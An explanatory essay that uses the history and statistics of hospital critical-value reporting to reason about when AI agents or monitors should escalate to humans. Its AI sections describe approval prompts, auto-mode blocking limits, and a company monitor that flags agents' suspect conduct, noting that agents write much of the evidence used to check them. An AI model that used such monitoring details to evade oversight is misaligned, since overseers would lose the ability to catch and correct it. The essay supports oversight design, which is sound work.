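# What Hospital Critical-Result Reporting Teaches About Escalating AI Agent Outputs to Humans

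## How hospitals came to telephone dangerous test results

A laboratory test result is critical if it suggests that a patient's life is in danger unless someone acts quickly, and if there is something they can do. Laboratory staff telephone a nurse or doctor with such a result rather than wait for a doctor to see it in the patient's chart. They check that the person has heard correctly and record the call. The practice began in Los Angeles around 1970 and is now standard in hospitals worldwide. AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions of their own, have brought a similar problem to other workplaces. An agent, or a system monitoring it, has to decide when to interrupt a person, whom to tell, and what to do if nobody responds.

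### The 1969 case and the first list

One evening in 1969, a young man arrived alone and in a coma at the Los Angeles County–University of Southern California Medical Center. Someone had found him in a downtown hallway. He had a cut on his scalp, so the doctors admitted him to the neurosurgical service and sent blood and urine to the laboratory. The results were normal except for his glucose, which was 6 mg per 100 mL. A healthy fasting level is roughly 70 to 100. The brain depends on glucose, and injecting it can reverse this kind of coma if done early enough.

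The printed results reached the ward within two hours of the specimens' arrival at the laboratory. The junior doctors on duty were busy with several other very ill patients and did not notice them, and the ward staff did not pass them on. The next morning an intern saw the glucose result and gave the man glucose at once, but the brain damage was already irreversible and he died soon afterwards. George Lundberg, the pathologist who then ran the hospital's laboratories, tells the story in *The Origin and Evolution of Critical Laboratory Values* (2023). The measurement was correct and fairly quick. The scalp wound had given the doctors a plausible explanation for the coma, which may be why nobody looked for the glucose result.

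Lundberg responded with a short list of tests and a strict procedure. A committee chose the tests and set a critical limit for each numerical one, the threshold beyond which a result counts as critical. An institution's written list of these tests and limits is called its critical list. The first critical list covered sodium, potassium, glucose, calcium and bicarbonate, the pressures of oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood, measures of clotting, platelets and red cells, and bacteria in the blood and bacteria in the spinal fluid, both signs of serious infection. Lundberg listed 13 entries in 2023, but *Is the critical value reporting system truly life saving?* (Lundberg, 2010) put the number at 15.

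The laboratory worker who found a critical result first verified it, then telephoned a responsible person on the ward. The worker could not just leave a message, because the person who answered had to agree to find a physician who could act quickly. The laboratory recorded the times and names. Lundberg's team called these results "panic values", but critics objected that good doctors should never panic, and the name became "critical values".

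The article on the system came about by chance, when a publisher's representative visiting the laboratory to negotiate a book asked for one, according to *Critical lab values* (2024), an anniversary essay that Lundberg wrote for the trade magazine *Medical Laboratory Observer*. The magazine published the article in March 1972, without peer review, and with a brightly coloured pull-out chart that the editors modelled on the centrefold of a men's magazine. By Lundberg's account, within weeks the chart hung on hundreds of laboratory notice boards and laboratories across the United States had adopted their own versions.

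Hospitals could adopt the system easily because it needed a telephone but no computer, the list was brief, and clinicians already knew what to do about each item on it. Each hospital could also choose its own tests and limits instead of using those from Los Angeles. Accreditation bodies soon required hospitals to have some system of this kind. Lundberg contrasts this rapid adoption with that of other medical improvements, which can take 15 years or more to reach general use.

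However, the evidence for both the speed and the benefit comes mainly from him, and he was writing decades later. His accounts differ in small ways. In the 2010 version, for example, the glucose result reached the ward by fax. He writes that the system worked but gives no count of deaths before and after it. Laboratories adopted it because it seemed obviously right. *Visualization of Critical Limits and Critical Values Facilitates Interpretation* dates the first national surveys of critical limits to between 1990 and 1993, about twenty years after hospitals began making the calls.

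### The two-part definition

The original 1972 definition has lasted better than the name, and Fantz's *Critical Values*, a teaching presentation for laboratory staff, quotes it. Under that definition, a result is critical if it reflects a bodily state "at such variance with normal as to be life-threatening" unless someone acts promptly, and if some corrective action is possible.

The first part concerns danger, not just abnormality. A patient with long-standing kidney disease may live for years with results far outside the normal range, and a telephone call about them at three in the morning would achieve nothing. The second part concerns whether anyone can act on the result. If it reveals an untreatable condition, an urgent call can't change the outcome. A glucose of 6 meets both parts, because the patient will die or suffer brain damage without treatment, and any ward can provide it.

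The first part of Lundberg's definition includes urgency, which he later treated separately. In *Critical (Panic) Value Notification*, an editorial in the medical journal *JAMA*, Lundberg (1990) proposed the name "vital values" for results that are life-threatening and treatable but less urgent. His examples were a culture positive for tuberculosis and a cervical smear positive for cancer, whereas a typical critical result was a potassium level of 2.6 mmol/L. The second part of his definition also became stricter, from requiring only that some corrective action be possible in 1972 to describing a life-saving intervention that staff can carry out quickly by 2023.

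The action clause narrows down who needs to hear about a result. Once a hospital has said what the remedy is, it needs to reach someone who can give that remedy or fetch a person who will.

### One low glucose result, from analyser to treatment

Suppose a hospital sets its lower critical limit for glucose at 45 mg per 100 mL, and an analyser measures 31 in a sample from a surgical ward. Software compares the result with the limit. *Analysis of laboratory critical values at a referral Spanish tertiary university hospital* describes how, at Bellvitge University Hospital in Spain, a red warning flag then appears automatically in the laboratory's computer system.

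Staff next check whether the result is believable. Blood cells keep consuming glucose inside the tube, so a sample left too long can give a falsely low reading. Telephoning the ward about that reading would be a false alarm, meaning an alert about something that needed no urgent attention. The opposite error is a miss, where a dangerous case triggers no alert or someone wrongly dismisses the alert.

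If the result is confirmed, the technician telephones it in. Under Stanford Health Care's *Critical Values* policy, a nurse or doctor must take the call and repeat the result to the caller. This repetition, called read-back, catches errors such as a "31" heard as "81". The caller records the recipient's name and title and the time. If nobody answers, the caller tries the physician's answering service or a covering physician. A fixed order of further people or steps to try is called a fallback ladder. Some hospitals add a time limit. Under Children's Minnesota's *Critical Limits for Laboratory Test Values*, staff have 20 minutes from detecting the result to begin notifying a caregiver, after which a separate chain-of-command policy applies.

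Someone then has to give the patient glucose, and neither read-back nor an acknowledgement (a record that a person received or opened an alert) shows that this has happened. A nurse can repeat "31" correctly, write it down, and then turn to another patient whose heart has stopped. So it matters whether the alert has a named owner, the one person on record as responsible for acting on it. Lundberg's procedure came close to creating one by making the person on the telephone agree to find a physician.

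### The brain-to-brain loop

Around 1970, most laboratory staff thought of a test as studying a specimen to produce a result. Lundberg's own laboratory timed its tests from when a specimen arrived to when a final result was available somewhere in the laboratory, since the staff could not control what happened outside it. The glucose test of 1969 was a success by that measure.

Lundberg came to think that tests were being treated as finished too early. In an interview with Damjanov, *Peer-to-Peer, Featuring George Lundberg*, he dates his phrase for the longer process, the "brain-to-brain loop", to 1971. In this loop, a test begins when one person thinks of ordering it and ends when another has received the result, evaluated it and acted. MLO lists nine steps: ordering, collection, identification, transportation, preparation of the specimen, analysis, reporting, interpretation and action. A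 problem at any step makes the whole test a failure. By this count, the 1969 test failed at interpretation, the eighth step, or at reporting, the seventh, if an unread paper report does not count as reporting.

The number of steps has varied. The 1990 editorial has 11 because it counts the clinician's question and the choice of test as separate steps, and in 2014 Lundberg proposed adding the patient's outcome to the usual nine. That addition answers an objection raised in *Closing the brain-to-brain loop in laboratory testing* (Plebani and Lippi, 2011). The paper explains that an open-loop system makes decisions on preset criteria and gets no feedback, so it cannot correct its own errors. Plebani and Lippi regard even the nine-step version as open, because a laboratory that learns only that a doctor acted does not learn whether the test helped the patient.

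For notification alone, a closed loop is a process that ends only when someone has confirmed the needed action. This standard is less demanding than Plebani and Lippi's, but much more demanding than a completed telephone call. Lundberg was already leaning towards it in 1990, when he wrote that the laboratory worker who first recognises vital information may have to make sure that others receive it, interpret it and act on it.

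### AI agents and three kinds of escalation

An ordinary computer program follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. An agent receives a goal, often in plain language, and works out the steps as it goes. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Most current agents are language models connected to tools, which let them take actions such as running code, using outside software services and sending messages to other agents (Anthropic, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). The model chooses an action, observes the effect and chooses again, sometimes for hours.

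One person can follow a single agent closely but not hundreds, so Foster treats human attention as scarce. Escalation means passing a matter to a person for attention or a decision, and the reviewer is the person who receives and judges it. Each escalation causes some delay and uses some of the reviewer's attention, but not escalating risks an error that nobody can undo. Three kinds of escalation are in use, and some resemble the laboratory's telephone call much more closely than others.

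In an approval request, the agent waits for a person's permission before it acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works this way by default. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry lists running system commands, editing files and reading files outside the starting folder as actions that need the user's permission. The agent resembles a doctor seeking a countersignature more than a laboratory reporting a result. The comatose patient got worse while the paper lay unread, but when nobody answers an approval request, the work usually stops and the risky action isn't taken.

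According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is a form of alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each alert as the number of alerts grows. The share of alerts that concern a real danger is called the positive predictive value. If every request that users accepted was harmless, this value is at most 7% for these prompts. It could be higher if tired users approved some dangerous actions, and the acceptance rate alone is not enough to tell whether they did.

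A warning is an escalation about something the agent has found during its work, such as a failing disk, a leaked password or an urgent letter in a neglected mailbox. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic identified agents that monitor email and alert their operators to urgent business messages. Of the three kinds of escalation, a warning is the closest to a critical result. Like the laboratory, the agent reports a danger that lies outside it, and the harm grows until somebody responds. Lundberg's two-part definition fits if we replace danger to life with serious harm of any kind the operator cares about.

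The remaining kind is a flag about the agent's own conduct. It comes from a monitor, a separate system that reads an agent's actions and marks some of them for people to review. OpenAI has run one on the coding agents its staff use. The technology news site IT Brief UK reported that the monitor covered tens of millions of work sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions raised alerts of moderate severity, which went to the company's safety oversight and security response teams. That is fewer than one session in ten thousand, and many of the 1,000 came from staff provoking bad behaviour as a test. The monitor's role is like the laboratory's and the agent's is like the patient's, but the comparison is limited because an agent, unlike a patient, writes much of the evidence used to check it.

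The steps of the glucose call correspond to the parts of an escalation as follows.

| Hospital step | Approval request | Warning from the agent | Flag from a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | The agent settles on its next action | The agent reads a log, file or mailbox | The monitor reads the agent's actions |
| Compare with the limit | A permission rule covers the action | The agent judges the finding urgent | The monitor rates the conduct as suspect |
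| Check | The agent confirms what the action would affect | The agent looks for a harmless explanation | A slower second pass tests the first rating |
| Call | A prompt appears to the user | A message goes to the operator | An alert goes to a safety or security team |
| Read back | The user restates what the agent may do | The operator restates the problem | The reviewer restates what the agent did |
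| Record | A log keeps the request, the answer and the time | A log keeps the recipient and the time | A case file names the reviewer |
| Treat | The user allows, changes or refuses the action | Someone fixes the problem | The reviewer stops, restricts or clears the agent |

Two of these rows are looser comparisons than the others. An ordinary approval prompt has no equivalent of read-back, because a user can acknowledge a request by clicking "approve" without reading it. Preset limits are also harder to carry over. A laboratory offers a fixed menu of tests, many of which yield a number, so a committee can set limits for those tests before any patient arrives. An agent composes its actions as it works, so nobody can list them all beforehand. Some escalations do still depend on a number. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automatic checker approves actions in place of the user. If it blocks three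 in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the matter goes to a person.

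## Setting the threshold for an alert

Someone has to choose the threshold for any alert that depends on a number. If a hospital sets its lower glucose limit at 70 mg per 100 mL, staff will phone about many patients who are in no danger, but at 30, some patients may come to harm before anyone calls. Hospitals have been choosing these limits for more than fifty years, mostly by asking local doctors and copying one another, and for some tests the limits still differ widely. Anyone who runs AI agents similarly has to choose how risky an action must look before a person is alerted.

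### Where the limits come from

At Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok, pathologists and clinicians agree on the limits for critical results every one to two years, according to *The effect of laboratory critical value reporting on patient management*.

Most committees start from existing sources. The First Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University, in China, built its 2010 list from reports by the College of American Pathologists, which surveys laboratories, and from the safety requirements of the Chinese Hospital Association. Clinical experts then gave their views and a hospital committee approved the list, according to *Analysis of Laboratory Repeat Critical Values at a Large Tertiary Teaching Hospital*. Another common source is the first national survey of American limits, which covered 92 hospitals and was published in *JAMA* in 1990 by the pathologist Gerald Kost. Lusky (2008) reported in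 the trade magazine *CAP Today* that Fantz's team at Emory University in Atlanta read Kost's survey and a College of American Pathologists study when it reviewed its limits, and that Fantz spoke with laboratory directors at six academic centres.

Surveys of laboratory staff found similar results. *Critical values notification*, a 2015 survey of Nigerian laboratories, found 69 that notified clinicians of critical results. To set their limits, 27 had combined published literature with local opinion, 18 had used literature alone, 7 had used local opinion alone and 6 had reviewed laboratory practice. The other 11 did not answer. The researchers saw a list of limits at only 26 of the 69. In five Kuwaiti government hospitals, 32.1% of staff said that their list came from medical society recommendations, the most common answer, while 12.3% gave no basis for it (*Baseline assessment of staff perception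 of critical value practices in government hospitals*).

In *What Alert Thresholds Should Be Used to Identify Critical Risk Results*, Campbell, Georgiou and colleagues (2016) looked for the evidence behind these numbers by reviewing papers from 1995 to 2014 on limits for common blood tests in adults. Seventy percent of the papers reported limits that individual institutions had set, and 18% contained limits from surveys of laboratories or clinicians. Six professional bodies had recommended "starter sets" for laboratories to adapt, and pathologists had worked with clinicians on three of them. Only nine studies examined patient outcomes.

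The limits in these papers were similar in North America, Europe and Asia. This agreement may not be independent, because 46% of the papers referred to one or both of two American surveys from the early 1990s. Laboratories that copied the same surveys would agree even if the original numbers were poor. Campbell and colleagues concluded that recommendations from professional bodies were the best source available, even though these rested on consensus or outdated surveys.

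Campbell's training slides, *Data Extraction and Quality Assessment*, rank this evidence with studies of patient outcomes first, then recommendations from professional bodies, median limits from surveys, and finally the limits of a single institution. Within each level, a limit that laboratories and clinicians chose together ranks above one that either group chose alone. Campbell also suspects that the review missed some outcome studies because the search used only laboratory terms.

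Campbell (2022) notes in his doctoral thesis that starter lists rest mainly on expert opinion and current practice, which makes them hard to defend when a clinician objects to a limit.

### How much the limits vary

*Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results* (Osher and Kost, 2026) collects the lists of 417 hospitals from all 50 US states and Washington, D.C. The limits for INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, were among the most varied. Doctors use INR to adjust the dose of blood-thinning drugs such as warfarin, and usually aim for a value between 2 and 3. A higher value means a greater risk of bleeding.

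Among the 403 hospitals with an adult INR limit, the limits ran from 3 to 8. Only one hospital used 3, and 316 (78.4%) set theirs at 5 or more. Osher and Kost think limits that high are dangerous. They cite research in which the odds of bleeding inside the skull were about 8.8 times higher at an INR of 4 or more than in the target range, and each further unit roughly doubled the risk. But these relative risks don't show what share of patients at an INR of 4 will bleed, which a hospital would need to know to decide whether a call is worthwhile.

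Limits for bedside glucose meters vary too. Only 73 of the hospitals listed any. Their low limits ran from 40 to 70 mg per 100 mL, with a median of 50, and their high limits ran from 200 to 600. The American Diabetes Association considers a glucose below 54 to need immediate action, because the brain begins to run short of fuel at about that level. Yet 51 of the 73 hospitals set their low limit below 54, and 18 set it at 45 or lower. A reading of 46 would prompt no call at those 18 hospitals and an urgent call at most of the others.

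A hospital can also have two limits for the same test. Osher and Kost found 27 hospitals that listed an adult INR limit for both a bedside device and the central laboratory, and 10 of them set the bedside limit lower. All 10 hospitals that listed both limits for newborns also set the bedside limit lower.

An older study, *Critical values comparison* (Wagar, Friedberg and colleagues, 2007), found much more agreement among the limits that 163 laboratories used for seven tests, including potassium, calcium, haemoglobin and platelets. The limits varied only slightly across the central 80% of laboratories. These results differ from Osher and Kost's partly because the central 80% leaves out the most unusual laboratories and the seven tests didn't include INR or glucose. Wagar and colleagues also compiled a consensus list for other institutions to use. Such a list probably makes limits more alike,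 but it can make them more accurate only if the original limits were sound.

### Limits that tightened or loosened after 1990

Kost's group has twice compared the limits of the early 1990s with newer ones. The 2023 comparison used lists that 26 university hospitals had posted online. *Visualization of Critical Limits and Critical Values Facilitates Interpretation*, published in 2025, used lists from 50 major American medical centres. In the table below, a limit is "tighter" if staff now call about a less extreme result and "looser" if they now wait for a more extreme one. Partial thromboplastin time is another measure of how slowly blood clots.

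| Test | Median limit, 1990 | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low glucose, adults (mg per 100 mL) | 45 | 50 | 50 | Tighter |
| Low glucose, newborns (mg per 100 mL) | 31 | 40 | 40 | Tighter |
| High potassium, newborns (mmol/L) | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.9 | Tighter |
| Low calcium (mg per 100 mL) | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.0 | Looser |
| High magnesium (mmol/L) | 1.75 | 2.02 | 2.02 | Looser |
| Low platelets (billion per litre) | 30 | 20 | 20 | Looser |
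| Low white cells (billion per litre) | 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.4 | Looser |
| High white cells (billion per litre) | 30 | 50 | 50 | Looser |
| High partial thromboplastin time (seconds) | 80 | 120 | 110 | Looser |

Some of the more unusual limits have also disappeared. In 1990, hospitals' low limits for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, ranged from 4 to 15 g per 100 mL. A man counts as anaemic below about 13, so at least one hospital was making urgent calls about men with normal haemoglobin. By 2024, the limits ranged from 5 to 7.

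Nobody recorded why most of these limits moved. *Visualization of Critical Limits and Critical Values Facilitates Interpretation* suggests that some hospitals lowered their haemoglobin and platelet limits to avoid unnecessary transfusions, which carry their own risks. Others may have wanted fewer telephone calls. Part of the change may also come from the samples, because the 50 centres of 2024 were leading hospitals and not the same group as the 92 of 1990. A looser limit isn't necessarily worse. To judge that, we would need to know what happened to patients whose results fell between the old and new limits, such as a platelet count of 25, which would have prompted a call at a typical hospital in 1990 but not in 2024.

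### Limits from mortality data

A hospital can check its alert limits against its own records of what happened to patients. In *Establishing an Evidence Base for Critical Laboratory Value Thresholds*, Doering, Plapp and Crawford (2014) examined deaths after critical and nearly critical results across five years of hospital admissions, 165,066 in all. Some limits, such as the one for high potassium, identified patients at risk of dying. The limits for high haemoglobin were too cautious, while the limit for lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen, was not cautious enough.

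High potassium can stop the heart. Patient data can show how the risk rises with the potassium level, but someone still has to decide how much risk justifies a call. Of patients with a level of 5.8 or 5.9 mmol/L, 2.5% died in hospital within 48 hours. The share was 3.2% at 6.2 to 6.3 and 3.9% above 6.4, compared with an overall in-hospital death rate of 2.0%. Because the risk climbs gradually, there is no obvious point at which to start calling. Doering and colleagues judged 6.2 appropriate. A laboratory team elsewhere counted cardiac arrests and cases of shock instead of deaths, and found them in 9% of episodes between 6 and 7, 26% between 7 and 8, and 92% above 8. That team preferred a limit of 7.

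One proposal is to call when the chance of death reaches 90%. In an American intensive-care database, that cut-off gives an upper INR limit of 10 and a lower glucose limit of about 27 mg/dL. Limits this extreme would cause very few false alarms, but many of the calls would come too late for treatment to help.

A deeper problem with mortality data is that the patients in the records were treated. Suppose a certain low glucose level would kill 20% of patients if untreated, and telephone calls and prompt treatment save nine in ten of those who would have died. The records will show a death rate of 2%. A committee that took this for the true danger might stop the calls, and the death rate would climb back towards 20%. Statisticians call it confounding when something other than the test result, here the treatment, affects the outcome and distorts the comparison.

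Confounding can also make a result look more dangerous than it is. A dying patient usually has many abnormal results, and correcting one of them may not help. Of 890 patients who died with a diagnosis of high potassium over five years, investigators attributed only four deaths to the potassium. *Assessment of Intensive Care Unit Laboratory Values That Differ From Reference Ranges* (Tyler, Du and colleagues, 2018) found that deaths among 38,605 intensive-care patients became much more common once lactate passed 4.0 mmol/L, but it warns that an abnormal value may be a harmless side effect of illness, or even part of the body's attempt to compensate for it.

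Campbell and colleagues found nine outcome studies, none of which had dealt with confounding. An experiment would solve this problem, but it would mean leaving some patients with dangerous results untreated, which no ethics committee would allow, so researchers have to rely on careful observation. Campbell's slides recommend checking that the patients on either side of the limit were otherwise similar, that the harm came after the result, and that a more extreme result brought more harm. The follow-up should also be short, because a death months later is weak evidence that the danger was imminent.

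AI agent logs have the same flaw. If a monitor blocks every attempt to delete a database, the logs will contain no cases of harm from deleted databases. A team relying on them could conclude that the monitor was unnecessary.

### When an alert is worth its cost

A short calculation can determine how much risk justifies an alert. Let p be the probability that a case is a real danger. Let c be the burden of an alert, which covers the reviewer's time and the interruption, and let L be the harm from a missed danger. Let r be the probability that a reviewer who receives an alert about a real danger catches it.

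If there is no alert, the expected cost is pL. If there is an alert, we pay c for certain, and the reviewer still misses a share 1 − r of the real dangers, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − r)L. The alert is worthwhile when it is the cheaper option:

c + p(1 − r)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves c < prL, and so the rule is to alert when

p > c / (rL)

If an alert carries a loss of 1 unit and a miss a loss of 50, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%, with a perfect reviewer (r = 1). With a reviewer who catches only half of the real dangers (r = 0.5), it is 1/25, or 4%. For a case with a 3% chance of being dangerous, staying silent has an expected loss of 1.5. Alerting the perfect reviewer reduces this to 1, but alerting the weaker reviewer raises it to 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, so the alert is worth sending only to the perfect reviewer.

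With a threshold of 2%, 49 out of 50 borderline alerts will be false alarms, but under the rule they are still worth sending. A low positive predictive value therefore doesn't prove that a limit is wrong, because the right limit depends on how bad a miss would be.

A lower r, meaning a worse reviewer, raises the threshold. Under this rule, the people who are worst at handling alerts are sent fewer of them, and more dangers go unreported. If r falls to 0.02 in this example, the threshold reaches 100% and no alert is worth sending. At that point it would make more sense to improve the review than to adjust the threshold.

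The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a hospital's limit how it weighs a call against a missed bleed. If the risk of bleeding doubles with each unit of INR above 4, a patient at 8 has about 16 times the risk of a patient at 4. Suppose one hospital calls at 4 and another at 8, and their doctors respond equally well. The second hospital is then acting as if a call were 16 times as burdensome, relative to a missed bleed, as it is at the first. I doubt either committee intended this.

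Somebody will often notice the danger without an alert, but the formula assumes nobody does. If a person would catch it anyway with probability q, the alert adds only r − q, and the threshold becomes c / ((r − q)L). With r at 0.5 and q at 0.25, the threshold in the example rises from 4% to 8%. This may be why the Zhejiang hospital calls about platelet counts at 20 billion per litre on most wards but only at 10 billion on the haematology ward, where doctors expect low counts and watch for them. An agent working in a test environment that engineers check every hour could also have a higher threshold than one working overnight on live customer data.

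The formula also treats c and r as fixed, although both can get worse as the number of alerts grows. p has to be the probability of a danger that someone can still avert, in line with the second part of Lundberg's definition.

### Calibrating an agent's risk score

A monitor usually gives each action a score from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean that 70% of the actions with that score are dangerous. A score is calibrated if it matches the real frequency, so that about 2% of the actions scoring 0.02 turn out to be dangerous. The rule works only with calibrated scores, because it compares p with a ratio of costs.

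In *Short-term All-cause In-hospital Mortality Prediction by Machine Learning Using Numeric Laboratory Results*, Shimada, Nakabayashi and Komatsu (2023) trained a model at a Tokyo hospital to predict death within seven days from a patient's test results. They compared it with the hospital's critical list on tests held out of training. Of 400 tests from the last week of a patient's life, the critical list flagged 239 (59.8%) and the model flagged 382 (95.5%). The model also raised slightly fewer false alarms, 5,474 against 5,842. On data from the following six months, the list flagged 52.1%. The paper gives two conflicting figures for the model over that period, 78.1% and 89.6%, but both are well above the list's.

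So the model is better than the list at identifying which patients are likely to die. But its scores are not probabilities of death. Only 0.6% of the tests came from the last week of a patient's life. To help the model learn from so few examples, the researchers trained it on all 934 of them and an equal number of the other tests. A score of 0.5 means an even chance of death in that sample, but a much lower chance on the wards, where tests from the last week of life are far rarer.

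The correction uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The researchers kept 934 of about 154,500 ordinary tests, or 0.6%, so the real odds are about 0.006 times the odds implied by the score. If the model was well calibrated on its training sample, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of only 0.6%. A real probability of 2% needs a score of about 0.77, and 4% needs about 0.87. Someone who treated the scores as probabilities and called whenever one passed 0.02 would call about some patients with only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying that week.

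Developers who test a monitor on a mixture of normal and staged bad behaviour face the same problem. Suppose half of the test sessions are dangerous, but only one in 10,000 sessions is dangerous in real use. If the monitor is perfectly calibrated on the test sessions, a real session that it scores at 0.995 has only about a 2% chance of being dangerous.

Shimada and colleagues' model also gave higher scores to patients in the palliative care unit. Those patients were more likely to die, but an urgent call would have changed nothing for many of them. Calibration can't fix a score that predicts the wrong thing, so a team should first decide which harms it wants the score to predict.

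To check calibration, a team can group past actions by score, have people judge a random sample from each group, and compare the share they find dangerous with the score. The samples must be large when danger is rare. Among 200 actions that score 0.02, we would expect four dangerous ones if the true rate is 2% and eight if it is 4%. But at a true rate of 2%, chance could easily produce two or seven, so the team could not tell the two rates apart. With 1,000 actions, the expected numbers are 20 and 40, which are much easier to tell apart.

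The sample has to include actions that raised no alert, or the team won't see what the monitor missed. For actions the monitor blocked, reviewers have to judge what would have happened, or engineers can replay the action in an isolated copy of the system. The team should repeat the check whenever the agent, its tools or the monitor changes. Hospitals that set separate INR limits for bedside devices make a similar allowance, because the same number can mean different things on different instruments. Until a team has done this check, it can use the scores to decide which actions to review first, but not where to stop reviewing.

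### When people disagree about the risk

Calibration depends on reviewers' judgements of which actions were dangerous, and reviewers agree only moderately. If three out of five call an action dangerous, the team can record it as 0.6 instead of recording the majority's "yes". The calibrated score then reflects how divided the reviewers were.

It also helps to find out what the disagreement is about. Suppose two engineers are arguing about whether an agent should ask before it changes customer records. If one thinks the agent gets one change in 1,000 wrong and the other thinks one in 20, they disagree about p, and checking a sample of past changes could settle it. If they agree on the error rate but one thinks a mistake would be a nuisance and the other a disaster, they disagree about L. More data on the agent won't help much with that, and the people who would bear the loss should have a say.

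The team may not need to settle on a single value of L. Suppose estimates of L run from 20 to 100, an alert counts as a loss of 1, and r is 0.5. The threshold is then 10% at the low estimate and 2% at the high one. Everyone would send an alert above 10% and nobody would below 2%, so only the cases in between are in dispute. For a case at 5%, staying silent is worse than sending the alert by 1.5 units on average if L is 100, while sending it is worse by only 0.5 if L is 20. If both estimates seem equally likely, the team should send the alert.

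Hospitals have had to settle such disputes without a formula. An Australian and New Zealand working party proposed that laboratories call clinicians about potassium results above 6.2 mmol/L for everyone older than about six months, and asked senior clinicians in New South Wales whether they agreed. Of the 79 who answered, 57 agreed, nine wanted 6.0 and nine wanted 6.5. The working party kept 6.2. Laboratories may choose a different limit after talking to their clinicians, but the working party asks them to record what they changed and why.

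## Sorting alerts by urgency

A hospital with a single critical limit for each test can only phone the doctor with a result at once or leave it in the chart. This works for a glucose of 6 mg/dL, which may kill the patient by morning, but not for a culture that is positive for tuberculosis. That patient needs treatment too, and missing the result altogether may do a lot of harm, but the doctor can hear about it the next afternoon instead of at three in the morning with little risk.

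Lusky describes how Dennis Dietzen, who directed the core laboratory at St. Louis Children's Hospital, divided results into "must know now" and "must know". High ammonia is "must know now" because it can permanently damage a child's brain before anyone reads the result. A positive sweat test for cystic fibrosis is "must know" because, although the disease is serious, diagnosing it a couple of days later won't make a child need a lung transplant any sooner.

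Putting both kinds on one critical list can delay the urgent ones. Emory's laboratories once had a low critical limit for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. When the software released results automatically, they reached the medical record in three minutes on average. Results beyond the limit averaged 30 minutes (the median was 11) because a technologist had to report each one by phone and document it before releasing it. The emergency department watched a tracking board and preferred to get the numbers quickly, so it agreed to a limit ten times higher.

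The cost rule for setting a threshold can be extended to two kinds of alert. Suppose a telephone call costs 1 unit, an inbox message costs 0.1 and a missed danger costs 50, and a doctor who gets a call averts 90% of real dangers. If the harm comes within the hour, few doctors will open a message in time, so let the message avert only 10%. The call is better than the message when

p > (extra burden of the call) / (extra share of dangers averted × loss) = 0.9 / (0.8 × 50)

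which is about 2%. If the harm takes days to develop, the message might avert 88%. The call then adds only 2 percentage points, and the threshold becomes 0.9 / (0.02 × 50), or 90%. The message is worth sending from a probability of about 0.2%. So a slow danger can justify a message at a much lower probability than a fast one justifies a call, even though the loss is the same in both cases.

### Levels of urgency in hospitals

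Lundberg's "vital values" were an early attempt at a second level. Lundberg considers these results as important to act on as critical ones, so the two levels differ only in how fast someone must act. His laboratory also sorted its tests by whether a result could affect a patient's care within one hour, four hours, 24 hours or longer. The laboratory guaranteed times for results, and in return doctors could no longer mark an order as urgent.

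In *Critical results*, Buffone gives two reasons for separating critical results from merely important ones. Critical results carry strict rules on who may take the call, how quickly staff must make it and what they must write down. Applying those rules to merely important results uses up the laboratory's time, and the extra calls may cause alert fatigue. Laboratories can send less urgent results by electronic message.

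The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), which writes guidelines for laboratories, makes a similar distinction in *Management of Critical- and Significant-Risk Results* (2015). A "critical-risk" result indicates an immediate threat to life, while a "significant-risk" result is not immediately life-threatening but has to be evaluated sooner than routine reporting would allow. The guideline recommends reporting critical-risk results within one hour. *National survey on current situation of critical value reporting in 973 laboratories* argues that laboratories should check that figure for themselves before adopting it. CLSI is stricter than Buffone about significant-risk results, since it describes direct contact between people and confirmation of receipt as typical for both levels.

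The right level can also depend on where the patient is. *The communication of critical and unexpected pathology results* (Croal and Godber, 2026), guidance from Britain's Royal College of Pathologists, suggests reporting a magnesium of 0.4 mmol/L within two hours for a hospital patient, but within 24 hours for a family doctor's patient if the practice has closed. In haematology, it bases the levels on what the doctor will do next: treat or admit the patient immediately, arrange an assessment for the next working day, or refer the patient to a clinic.

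In 2008 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota was planning a second, less urgent level of alerts that would cover cardiology and radiology as well as the laboratory. The first laboratory test on it was INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. Staff already telephoned about an INR of 6, and the plan would also send the doctor an inbox message when a hospital patient's INR was above 5. The new level also included heart tracings with a long QT interval, a sign that certain antibiotics could trigger a fatal rhythm. This finding doesn't require anyone to go to the patient immediately, but the doctor has to know about it before prescribing.

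Paula Santrach, who chaired the responsible committee at Mayo, told Lusky that she separated the levels by asking whether a result was important enough to interrupt the doctor's work and turn the doctor's attention to this one patient. If so, it was critical; otherwise it still went to the inbox so that nobody would miss it. Her test is useful because it makes the committee weigh the new alert against whatever the doctor is already doing, which the committee can't judge from an abnormal number alone.

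Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *Critical Values / Semi-Urgent Results List* now counts any INR of 5.0 or more as critical, so the band that was to get an inbox message no longer exists. This is closer to what Osher and Kost would want, given their figures on bleeding. Mayo still uses the second level, mostly for infections, but no longer relies on an inbox for it. Under Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *Semi-Urgent Results Policy*, staff hold these results from 5 p.m. to 8 a.m. and then telephone them, with read-back. This avoids overnight calls about these results while still confirming that someone has heard them.

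Cleveland Clinic Laboratories' *Critical and Urgent Values & Results*, a list for outside clients, classifies an INR above 5 as urgent, the lower of its two levels. Staff report critical results within 30 minutes, by what the list calls "interruptive" notification, and aim to call urgent ones within about two hours. A patient with an INR of 5.5 is therefore critical at Mayo but only urgent at Cleveland. Disagreement over a limit matters less when there is a second level, because somebody calls that day or the next morning under either list, whereas with one level a patient just below the limit gets no call.

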